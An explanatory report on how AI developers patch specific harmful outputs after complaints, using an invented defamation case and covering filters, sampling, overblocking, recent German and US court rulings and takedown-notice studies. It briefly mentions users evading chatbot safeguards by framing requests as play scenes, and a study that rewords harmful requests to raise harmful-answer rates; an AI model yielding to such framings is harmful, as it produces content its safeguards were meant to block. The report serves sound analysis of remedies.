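# Patching Specific Harmful Outputs of Deployed AI Models in Response to Complaints

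## How a reported output can be blocked in a deployed model

Developers of AI chatbots and image generators regularly hear from people harmed by a particular output, such as a man whom a chatbot described as a murderer or an author whose book a model reproduced pages at a time. A *notice* is a complaint that identifies a particular output and explains why it is harmful or unlawful. A *patch* is a change to the deployed system meant to stop that output or a narrow class of similar outputs. Developers patch because retraining a large model for every complaint would be far too expensive.

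Blocking reported outputs has a precedent in internet law. Under *notice-and-takedown*, a website that hosts other people's material removes an item after someone reports it. In *Large Libel Models*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a counterpart for AI, *notice-and-blocking*, in which a developer stops its system from generating a reported output again. A host can deal with a reported file by deleting it, but a developer that blocks an answer may have greatly reduced the harm or removed only the reported instance, and outsiders may not be able to tell which for months.

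### What a deployed system consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions in academic papers, laws and technical standards, and defines a model narrowly as its trained parameters plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. Everything else is part of the surrounding system. The parameters, or *weights*, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they usually stay fixed once the model is in use.

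*FALC* (2026), a framework for investigating AI incidents, sorts that surrounding software by whether it runs before the model, after it, or independently of it. Before the model runs, an *input filter* may check the user's question and reject it. The system then combines the question with a *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and often with *retrieved documents*, which come from a database or web search and seem relevant. The model uses all of this text to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment. The software draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the draw departs from the most likely fragment. After the model produces an answer, an *output filter* can check it and withhold or change it.

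The developer can also use a product switch, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, to control whether the model answers at all. For example, the developer can turn off image generation in one country or send a fixed reply to every question about a named person.

Sun and colleagues treat the system prompt, the retrieval database and the temperature setting as outside the model, and a fine-tuning adapter (a small set of trained weights added to the original ones) as part of it. Filters are harder for them to classify because some are lists of forbidden words and others are small trained models. A developer can change a system prompt or a filter in an afternoon and undo the change just as fast. The model itself stays the same, though, so the change protects only the traffic that passes through that system. It does not protect another company's chatbot that runs the same model with its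 own prompt and filters.

Developers use several of these places at once. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which xAI lists safety training, system prompts, and input and output filters among its safeguards.

A bad output can also come from any of the parts. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of the companion app AlienChat over obscene output. The court attributed the fault to what they had built around the model, not to the underlying model. A Norwegian case suggests retrieval as a remedy. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the privacy organization noyb, reports that ChatGPT told a user, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons, in a made-up story that included his real home town and number of children. OpenAI later updated ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks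 who a person is, and the murder story stopped appearing. noyb worries that the falsehood may still be in the underlying model, with the search results only preventing it from appearing.

### A file has an address and an answer does not

Notice-and-takedown depends on complaints that identify specific material. The Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that a notice under US copyright law must contain enough information for the host to locate the material, which often means a web address. The host then removes the material or disables access to it and informs the person who uploaded it. That person can object, and unless the complainant goes to court, the host must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days. The EU's Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, is stricter about location, requiring hosts to make it easy to submit notices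 that give the "exact electronic location" of the item.

Takedown can also leave copies online. The Copyright Office tells complainants that reported material that seems to have come back may be a different copy. But that copy has its own address, so a second notice can deal with it.

Apart from a log of the conversation, the system does not store a chatbot's answer anywhere, so there is no address to take it down from. The model produced the answer through a series of random draws and will make new draws for the next user. For this reason, *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) predicted that "take down" for generative models would end up looking like output filtering. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that a notice to a generative system, unlike one to a host, concerns outputs that do not exist yet, and that these may differ from one another and resemble the reported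 one in different ways.

Deleting whatever the model learned the falsehood from is hard because, as the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains, training disperses the influence of each example throughout the model, and nobody can easily trace it. For an invention like the Holmen story, there may be no source document to delete. Retraining without the offending data is possible in principle, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a model that never saw a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The same paper describes the usual alternative, *output suppression*, as making an unwanted output less likely, with no guarantee that it never appears.

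In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the randomness matters. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five safety-trained open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. With the randomness turned off and one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These are small models with no filters around them, and an automated judge that wrongly flags even one in several thousand answers would inflate the 10,000-sample figures. The percentages therefore do not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but there too one clean answer is very weak evidence that the harmful one has gone.

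The wording of a request affects whether a model gives a harmful answer at least as much as chance does. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, using ordinary language and without trying to trick the model being tested. For the model Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated probability of a harmful answer of about one in a million. The worst of its 25 rewrites had a probability of 19%, roughly 200,000 times higher, though a human reader would take the two questions to be the same. A patch can therefore only lower an output's probability over some range of requests, and it is important to find out how wide that range is.

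### An invented example: Anna Berg

The following case is invented, and later sections reuse it. A chatbot falsely tells users that Anna Berg, a private person, was convicted of fraud. Users ask 10,000 questions about her each month, which is far more than most private people attract but keeps the arithmetic easy. The false conviction appears in 3% of the answers, or 300 answers a month.

The 3% is an average over many different questions. Write n₁, n₂ and so on for the number of times a month that users ask each distinct question, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability that the answer contains the falsehood. The monthly harm is then

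H = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + … = 300.

A patch lowers the probability of the harmful output for some prompts. Suppose Anna Berg's notice quotes the question "Who is Anna Berg?", and that this wording accounts for 40 of the 300 false answers the model gives each month. A patch that fires only on that wording blocks the false answer every time she checks it with that question, but the model still gives the other 260 false answers each month.

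The *generalization* of a patch is the extent to which it also stops *harmful variants* it was not built from. A harmful variant is a request with the same harmful content in different wording, spelling or language. In this example, it is any other request that leads the model to repeat the false claim of a conviction, such as "Has Anna Berg ever been in court?", a question about "Ana Berg", or the original question in Norwegian.

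*Overblocking* is the opposite fault, in which the patch stops harmless outputs along with the harmful one. It affects *benign neighbours*, harmless requests that share words or structure with the reported one, such as "Where does Anna Berg work?" or "Who is Anna Karlsson?". If the developer refuses every question that contains Anna Berg's name, the 9,700 other answers disappear along with the 300 false ones. OpenAI faced this problem in a real case, when an earlier noyb complaint reported that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on that complaint, OpenAI answered that it could filter on the complainant's name, but only by filtering all information about that person.

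A patch can have either fault or both. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) scores the two separately because a patched model's refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the patch is precise or too broad.

*Recurrence* is the return of the reported output in the same product after a patch. If the developer replaced the chatbot's model and forgot to carry over the rule about Anna Berg, the chatbot would go back to giving 300 false answers a month.

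*Displacement* is harm that moves to another wording, product, model or victim because of the patch. Suppose an output filter withholds any answer that contains both "Anna Berg" and "fraud", and the system generates new answers until one passes. Some of the new answers may accuse her of embezzlement. Others may attribute the conviction to her business partner, who has sent no notice and doesn't know about the accusation. Users who get a refusal may also ask a different chatbot.

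A false answer counts as displacement only if it occurs because of the patch. If the chatbot accused her of embezzlement 20 times a month before the patch and still does so 20 times a month afterwards, the patch failed to generalize to that accusation but displaced nothing. If the count rises from 20 to 150, then 130 of those accusations are displacement, and a patch that seemed to prevent 300 false answers a month has prevented a net 170.

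### The order of the work

The work has eight steps from complaint to conclusion, but they are not always done in order. If an output could get someone hurt, a developer may reasonably put a crude, broad block in place within the hour and do the checking while it is active.

1. Receive the notice. With no address to point to, the notice has to carry other information: the question, the answer, the product, the date, the language. Anna Berg may have only a screenshot that a colleague sent her. She has no way of seeing the other 299 answers, because they appear in strangers' private conversations.

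2. Verify it. Someone has to establish that Anna Berg has no fraud conviction, since a person who does have one has every reason to send the same notice. Website hosts have long struggled with this. In a review of research on takedowns, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society observes that companies mostly do not know the facts behind the disputes that reach them, and that granting a request without questioning it is the cheapest course.

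3. Reproduce the output. At a rate of 3%, a single attempt fails 97 times in 100. The chance of seeing the falsehood at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.97ᵏ, so the developer needs 99 attempts to have a 95% chance. At a rate of one in 10,000 it would need about 30,000. "We could not reproduce it" after five tries is therefore no ground for closing a case. The attempts should also run on the configuration that produced the answer, and this takes preparation: *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's paper on its own language model, advises operators to log the model version, prompt template and sampling settings for exactly such investigations.

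4. Choose where to patch. The candidates are the parts described above, and the cause should guide the choice. If the falsehood comes from a web page that the system retrieves, changing the weights is wasted effort. If it comes from the weights, removing one page from the search results will do little.

5. Set the patch's breadth. It could cover one sentence, any answer that links Anna Berg to a crime, or every answer that names her. A wider patch usually generalizes better and overblocks more.

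6. Test it, on harmful variants and benign neighbours as well as on the reported question, and many times each, for the reason given under step 3.

7. Watch for recurrence. An absence of new complaints proves little, because most people who read that a stranger has a fraud conviction will believe it or shrug, and will not write to the developer. Low rates still matter at this stage. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found failures when it repeated identical prompts under fixed settings, and notes that even single-digit failure percentages mean frequent incidents at realistic volumes. A patch that brings Anna Berg's rate down from 3% to 0.3% is a good patch, and it leaves 30 false answers a month.

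8. Decide on a *wider fix*, meaning a change aimed at the cause of a whole class of harmful outputs, such as retraining, a return to an earlier version, or withdrawal of a feature. The developer's own tests may never have pointed to the problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of real-world use, which estimates how often a behaviour will occur after release, loses resolution once the behaviour is rare enough. A complaint can be the first sign of it. A chatbot that invents a conviction for Anna Berg has probably invented some for other private people, most of whom have never thought to ask it about themselves.

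## Deciding what a complaint obliges the developer to do

A developer's legal duties after it receives Anna Berg's notice depend on where she lives and what kind of harm she reports. Under some laws, the developer owes her nothing until she complains. Legislators and judges made most of the relevant rules for newspapers, web hosts and search engines, and courts do not yet agree on how to apply them to systems that invent claims.

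### Volokh's argument that notice creates knowledge

American libel law depends heavily on what the publisher knew. A public figure who sues must show *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A private person can often win by proving negligence and harm. Before any complaint, an AI company seems safe from a charge of actual malice, because nobody there knows at the design stage that the chatbot will invent a conviction for a particular stranger. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a 2023 Reason blog version of part of his article, Volokh argues that a complaint removes this protection.

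His example is a man he calls R.R. A chatbot attributed invented quotes about R.R. to real publications and reported a federal prosecution that does not appear in any record. Once R.R. tells the company, which can confirm the error with a couple of searches, someone there knows that the program is, or probably is, spreading a falsehood. If the company lets the program continue, it acts knowingly or recklessly.

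Volokh compares the company to a reporter who must investigate when her subject tells her, before publication, that the story is wrong. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a newspaper could be liable when nobody there had listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. Bookshops are in a similar position once they learn that a particular book they stock contains a particular libel.

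The argument holds only if the company can do something about the output, and Volokh proposes an output filter. The company writes code once to check each answer against a table of assertions the system should not make, then only has to add a line for each new falsehood, such as "Anna Berg, convicted of fraud". It doesn't have to change the model itself. Volokh thinks a company that takes reasonable steps of this kind fairly promptly should escape liability for knowing defamation even if some false answers still get through.

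Volokh admits that the filter would miss false answers worded slightly differently and would block some harmless mentions of the person who complained. He accepts both faults because the law would require only reasonable steps. If a company claims it can't build even a rough filter, he wants it to prove that, and he doubts that a company whose model does well on the bar exam could. But he thinks a company should not have to investigate an allegation that its chatbot accurately reports from a credible source, even if the subject denies it.

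Users get around chatbots' safeguards, for example by asking for the forbidden content as a scene from a play. Volokh argues in the Reason post that this hardly matters for libel, because the damage comes from people who type in a name wanting accurate information. Few of them will try to trick a filter, and those who do will probably distrust what they get.

That seems right about deliberate evasion, since a landlord checking on a prospective tenant has no reason to ask for a play. But the model also rewords its accusations on its own. The Munich publishers whose case is described below got two different sets of accusations from searches six days apart. A table compiled from the first answer would have missed the second answer's claim about bills that followed phone calls. A filter therefore needs to recognize a range of related accusations, although the notice usually gives only one.

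John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, reviewed Volokh's article in the online law journal Jotwell and found most of it persuasive. He agrees, for instance, that Section 230 will typically not help an AI company. That US statute shields websites from liability for their users' posts, but an AI program generates the defamatory text itself.

Goldberg's doubts are about what a victim can prove. A job applicant who can show that an employer rejected her because of a false answer has a strong claim. Someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot defames him, and doesn't know who else has seen the answer, will struggle to prove that it caused him damage. Anna Berg, with her colleague's screenshot, is in this second position. A prominent disclaimer would make judges and some juries even more sceptical.

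Goldberg also thinks that Congress may well limit liability for AI libel, as it did for internet platforms in the 1990s, and that it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much. If he is right, a developer could often ignore the duty that Volokh derives from notice and pay very little for doing so.

### American suits since then

The best-known American ruling so far, *Walters v. OpenAI*, does not test Volokh's theory because the plaintiff, the radio host Mark Walters, never asked OpenAI for a correction. The court therefore did not have to decide what OpenAI would have owed him after such a request. Walters sued because ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had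 shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and, much as Goldberg predicted, that he had suffered no damage.

The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google fits the theory better. He sued in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that Google's AI models had generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes, and that Google had failed to stop them despite his complaints. The following month, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. His earlier suit against Meta settled in August 2025, so it produced no ruling on what a developer must do after receiving notice.

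Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may be able to prove damage with evidence that few private individuals could produce. In its suit against Google, it alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

### The Munich judgment against Google

German courts first ask who made the disputed statement. A search engine that links to a defamatory page is an *indirect interferer*, and its operator has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Whoever makes the statement is a *direct interferer*, and a court can forbid them to repeat it whether or not they were at fault. A regional court in Munich classed Google as a direct interferer for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results (LG München I, 28 May 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

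The case began on 20 January 2026 with a search for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. The overview opened with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps. On 26 January the same search produced a different text, which added that the company sent unexpected bills after supposed phone calls. Both texts confused the publisher with unrelated firms and cited a law firm's warning article that does not mention it.

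On 2 February, lawyers for the publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, where they resubmitted the complaint. On 10 February, the search still returned a text with similar main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the notice, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overviews had changed to warn users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

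Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements for three reasons:

- The system had put the search results into its own words and its own structure, from the opening "Yes" to a closing section of advice on what to do.
- The overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made. PPC Land, a marketing news site that published a detailed account of the judgment, points out that the court gave this reason the most weight.
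- Without this liability, the publishers might have had no one to sue. The law firm had never written about them, and a duty limited to obvious violations would not have covered falsehoods that only come to light after a proper check.

Earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice had spared search engines from checking content in advance, partly because nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich court thought people could use it well enough without AI Overviews. It was also not persuaded by the argument about links, since a summary that users had to verify line by line would lose much of its value.

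The judgment is less clear on whether the developer must act before a complaint arrives. The court was willing to consider that a duty to check an overview might begin only when someone reports it, but it did not need to decide because the publishers had reported theirs by email and through the form. It refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, reasoning that Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone.

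*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that this part of the judgment may affect search operators more than the question of authorship does. It at least gives them a definite task, checking whether the cited pages support the claim. In the Munich case that would have taken minutes, since the main source never mentions the publisher. The task is harder to define when a chatbot answers from its weights and cites no sources.

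Another law firm's commentary, TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, raises the question of how Google could prevent false statements that nobody has told it about. The legally safest system would make no negative statements about anyone, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt. Such a system would overblock across the whole product, and developers would have much less reason to build it if they were liable only after being notified of a false statement.

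The order closely resembles Volokh's table. It lists eight assertions that Google may not repeat about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary, each tied to the overviews in evidence. Google objected that the request did not specify which search terms it covered. The court replied that the request did not have to, because the displayed text defined the prohibition well enough. Google could therefore still violate the order if its patch caught only the query "Verlagshaus24 scam" and the same accusation appeared in response to another question.

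Google also argued that there was nothing left to prohibit. Becker and Hill (2026) explain in *German Court holds search engine operator liable for "AI Overview"* that German law grants this kind of injunction only where there is a risk of repetition, and that Google maintained a revision through machine learning had removed the disputed text. The court accepted that the old overviews were not appearing at the time. But the overviews vary, and even by Google's account nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the old claims again. The usual way to end the risk of repetition in German law is to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it happens, and Google had not done so.

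This fits the sampling evidence described earlier, which showed that one clean answer proves little. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, although German courts impose such fines only when the offender is at fault. If Anna Berg won a similar order, each of the 30 false answers a month that remained after even a good patch could be a violation, so the developer might well refuse every question about her.

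The ruling is provisional, because the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction and full proceedings could still end differently. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors".

### Rulings in Hamburg, Hamm, Frankfurt and Berlin

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result eight months earlier. In August 2025, the Grok account on X told a user in an AI-generated reply that the campaign group Campact got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, and the account's operator offered no evidence that it had. In an order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) held that the operator was responsible for the statement because it had adopted the statement by presenting it on its account. The court added that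 users would give such posts extra weight because the AI describes its own statements as fact-based. Unlike most chatbot answers, this one was a public post that the operator could simply delete.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled on 12 May 2026 against a cosmetic clinic, Aesthetify, whose website chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists. After a consumer association complained, the clinic switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist) and a filter that removed the word from answers. The false statements stopped, but the filter would presumably also interfere with true answers about the real specialists the clinic had previously advertised on its staff.

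The clinic lost anyway. The court took the quick repair as evidence that the clinic controlled its chatbot and could have prevented the error before launch. As in Munich, the risk of repetition remained because the clinic had not signed an undertaking with a penalty. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026, and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm reasoning mainly shows that a good patch does not erase the original violation. Although a patch can be used as evidence of control, leaving the output in place after a complaint would be worse.

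On 10 September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected an application from a group of doctors who objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The court found that the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports. But the judges did think that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, that lets companies challenge false AI text under antitrust law.

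In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno concludes from the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm decisions that German courts are converging. He does not include a Berlin court's decision of 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, which rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI Overviews. The Berlin court called them a "new search result format", as quoted in The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, and reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other websites. The Munich claims were of a different kind, so both rulings can stand for now. But the two courts describe AI Overviews in incompatible ways, and a higher court will probably have to choose between them.

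### Deadlines and required results under other rules

Courts in these cases decided the duty after the fact. Other rules set the duty in advance, and they differ in how quickly a developer must act and what counts as having acted.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | A signed request from the person in an intimate image, or someone acting for them | 48 hours | Remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
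| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | A request from a person about whom the data are inaccurate | One month to respond, plus two in complex cases | Correct or erase the inaccurate data |
| Interim measures on generative AI, Article 14 (China) | The provider discovers illegal content | "Promptly" | Stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities |
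| Draft of those measures, April 2023 | The provider discovers a violation or a user reports one | Three months | Prevent the content from being generated again, by means such as further training |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI, copyright chapter (EU) | A precise and substantiated complaint from a rightsholder | A reasonable time | Deal with the complaint diligently |
| Stipulation in *Concord v. Anthropic* (US) | Written notice from the music publishers that safeguards against lyrics are failing | "Expeditiously" | Investigate and give a detailed written answer |

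The Take It Down Act sets the shortest removal deadline but has the narrowest scope. Congress passed it in 2025 to address intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. It doesn't cover Anna Berg's complaint, which is about text.

The Act is also poorly suited to images made by chatbots. Its removal duty applies mainly to services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content. A chatbot that shows a fake image to one user in a private conversation is probably not such a service. If the user posts the image on a social network, the network has to remove it, but the Act does not oblige the developer to stop its system from making another. The next image would differ in its details, so the duty to remove identical copies would not cover it.

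Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people would use the Act to remove lawful material. The 48-hour limit leaves platforms little time to check complaints, the Act gives posters no procedure to object, and a platform that removes too much in good faith is not liable. President Trump gave critics an example in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

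Data-protection law is the most obvious route for Anna Berg if she lives in Europe. It protects only natural persons, which is why LG München I could not apply it to the two publishers. It requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb's complaints against OpenAI depend on what that means for a model. In the Holmen case, noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. A working filter could satisfy the law if the regulator looked only at what users see, but it would not be enough if the regulator agreed that the false information is still in the weights.

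China's rules go further than the others in requiring providers to change the system. The draft of April 2023 would have given providers three months to ensure that a reported output could not recur, which is very hard to guarantee for a model that samples its answers at random. The final measures, in force since August 2023, dropped the three-month limit and the explicit duty to prevent a repeat. They still list further training as a way to correct the problem, and a separate article requires providers to run a complaints channel and publish their response times. The duty to correct covers illegal content in general, so it supports state censorship as well as helping people in Anna Berg's position.

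The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. AI companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to name a contact for rightsholders and to handle their complaints in a non-arbitrary way. They may disregard complaints that are clearly unfounded or that repeat one they have already answered. Complaints must concern the company's commitments under the chapter, which include reducing the risk of infringing outputs. A novelist whose book a model reproduces could use this contact, but the code doesn't guarantee that the output will stop.

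The *Concord* stipulation is an agreement between the parties to one lawsuit, which a federal judge in California approved in January 2025. Several music publishers had sued Anthropic because its model Claude reproduced song lyrics. Under the agreement, they can notify Anthropic when its safeguards fail, and Anthropic must explain how and when it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't. This is a weak remedy for any single output, but Anthropic also agreed to keep its existing safeguards and apply them to new models and products, which is more than most notice rules require. Under a similar term, the developer of Anna Berg's chatbot would have to apply the rule about her to any replacement model.

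## Judging whether a complaint is valid

A developer that receives Anna Berg's notice must judge whether it is true, usually without knowing her or the facts. The best evidence on how often complaints are wrong comes from notice-and-takedown, where researchers have spent two decades comparing notices with the material they target.

### How many takedown notices are wrong

The most detailed study, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), covers copyright complaints from 2013. It used a random sample of 1,826 removal requests, drawn from more than 108 million in Lumen, a public archive to which a few companies voluntarily send the notices they receive. With help from law students, the researchers compared each request by hand with the web page it targeted. In 28.4% of the requests, they found something that called the claim into question.

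Clear mistakes make up only a small part of that 28.4%. In 4.2% of all requests, the reported material did not match the work the sender wanted to protect. Keyword-search software probably caused many of these errors. A British music trade group, looking for songs by the singer Usher, reported the film *The House of Usher*. An agent for HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of the series *Girls*.

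The other problems leave more room for doubt. In 15.4% of requests, the sender had not met the law's requirements, nearly always because the request did not properly identify the work or the copy. Many of these senders gave the address of a search results page that listed several works, and they may well have had a good claim to one of them. In 7.3%, the material was something like a remix or a cover version, which might count as *fair use*, the exception in US law for some kinds of unlicensed copying. In 2.3%, the complaint concerned trademarks or other matters outside copyright. Some requests had several of these problems.

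"Questionable" means that a person should check the request before anyone acts on it, not that the request is wrong. The true error rate could be close to 4%. It could also be above 28%, because in 26% of cases the reviewers could no longer examine the reported material, and they counted those requests as valid unless they found another problem.

Google reported that it acted on 97.5% of the requests it received. At that rate, it would refuse 25 of every 1,000 notices. Suppose 280 of the 1,000 are questionable. If Google ignored merit, it would grant 273 of the questionable notices and refuse 7, along with 18 of the 720 sound ones. If it had perfect judgement and refused only questionable notices, it would still grant 255 of them. Even if it used every refusal on the 42 notices in 1,000 that target the wrong material altogether, it would grant 17 of those. A company that refuses so few requests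 can't be screening out most of the questionable ones. But Google does seem to exercise some judgement. Urban and colleagues cite a finding by the legal scholar Daniel Seng that Google honoured fewer than 86% of the requests from three of its trusted senders.

Supporters of copyright owners attacked the study within weeks. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate* (Madigan and Hartline, 2016) pointed out that 99.8% of the requests went to Google's web search, so the sample reveals little about sites such as YouTube and Facebook, where users upload the material. It also argued that senders must have identified the material well enough, since Google removed nearly all of it. But Google can remove a link to a page without knowing what on the page is supposed to infringe, so its compliance is not evidence that the claims were valid. The Nova Southeastern University blog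 post *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners* objected that Google had helped pay for the research, that the reviewers never did a full fair-use analysis, and that they counted clerical errors together with abuse.

Urban and colleagues had already conceded in the report that Google's notices "cannot be extrapolated to the entire world of notice sending". They also stated that their funders neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication. Daphne Keller, who wrote the Stanford Center for Internet and Society review and once handled removals at Google, calls their detailed 2017 reply to the critics very persuasive. The report's revised edition, published the same year, still describes the percentage of questionable notices as "surprisingly high". But the critics are right that 28% is not a general error rate, and we shouldn't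 expect the same figure for complaints to an AI developer.

A smaller part of the study, on Google Image Search, is probably a better guide to those complaints. Large companies' automated systems dominated the web search sample, but individuals and small businesses sent most of the image notices themselves. Of the 1,732 image search requests, 70.2% raised serious questions about their validity. More than half of the requests came from one person, who was complaining about material she considered defamatory or harassing, which the copyright procedure does not cover. Without her requests, the figure was still 36.8%. She may have had a real grievance and used the only complaint form that seemed to work.

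Joe Karaganis, who co-wrote the study, similarly told TorrentFreak in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* that human senders make more mistakes on average than automated ones. He said the problem with automation is volume, because nobody has time to look at the material any more.

### Complaints with another purpose

Some false complaints are deliberate. A *strategic notice* is a complaint sent for a purpose the complaint system was not built for, such as hurting a competitor or hiding true information.

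Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter examined 876 copyright takedown notices from 2002 to 2005, most of them sent to Google. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society review, 55% of the notices involved disputes between competitors, and 31% raised significant doubts about the copyright claim. A shop that gets a rival's page removed from search results may gain customers whether or not the rival copied anything. But rivals do copy each other's websites, so a competitor's notice can be both self-interested and correct. The motive therefore justifies checking the claim more carefully, but not rejecting it.

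One abusive sender can make complaints as a whole look less valid than they are. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren (2018) studied requests that asked Google to remove 9,890 web addresses on Israel's .il domain. About 66% of the requests concerned damage to someone's reputation, not copyright, and most of these came from a single abusive sender. Among the copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% targeted uses that were probably lawful. Sorting these complaints by sender would let a company separate one very active abuser from a fairly reliable group of other senders, instead of concluding from the total that most complaints were worthless.

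Researchers who study real notices often can't establish whether the complaints are true either. Several groups got around this by sending notices they knew to be false. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century political essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers and then complained under other names that it infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it. Researchers at Oxford did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked for the formal statements that US law requires, including a declaration under penalty of perjury.

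Rishabh Dara sent increasingly unreasonable requests to companies in India and found that some even removed material he had not complained about. These tests are small and mostly old, and they measure how companies respond to false notices, not how many they receive. But the Oxford result suggests that even asking for a signed statement may deter some senders, particularly if they would have to lie in it.

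US senders swear under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. Urban and colleagues recommended also requiring them to swear that the claim itself is accurate. The Nova Southeastern post objected that such penalties would fall on individual artists who make clerical errors. The same worry applies to Anna Berg, who may describe an answer inaccurately because she has seen it only in a colleague's screenshot. A developer could reasonably ask her to sign a statement that she has no fraud conviction without penalizing her for getting the date wrong.

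### Why companies remove too much and too little

A little algebra shows how strong a host's incentive to remove doubtful material is. Suppose a host believes that a complaint has probability q of being valid. If it refuses a valid complaint, it expects to lose L in legal fees and damages. If it grants an invalid one, it loses c, which may be no more than the goodwill of one annoyed user. The host saves money by granting the complaint whenever

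qL > (1 − q)c.

If, to use invented figures, L is $100,000 and c is $10, the host should grant any complaint that has more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being valid. It also has no financial reason to investigate, since discovering that a complaint is false would save at most $10, and an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more.

Hosts gave Urban and colleagues much the same reasoning. Damages for copyright infringement in the US can be high enough to bankrupt a small company, so most hosts preferred to remove doubtful material rather than risk the business over a dispute that mattered little to them.

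When L is close to zero, the same inequality predicts that the host will ignore complaints, including valid ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested this on X, although they did not put it in these terms. They generated nude images of five women who do not exist and used face-recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure the faces did not resemble anyone real. They posted each image ten times, once from each of ten new accounts. Then they reported 25 of the posts as copyright infringement, writing as the copyright owner, and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, writing as the woman in the picture. Every report asked X to remove the image immediately.

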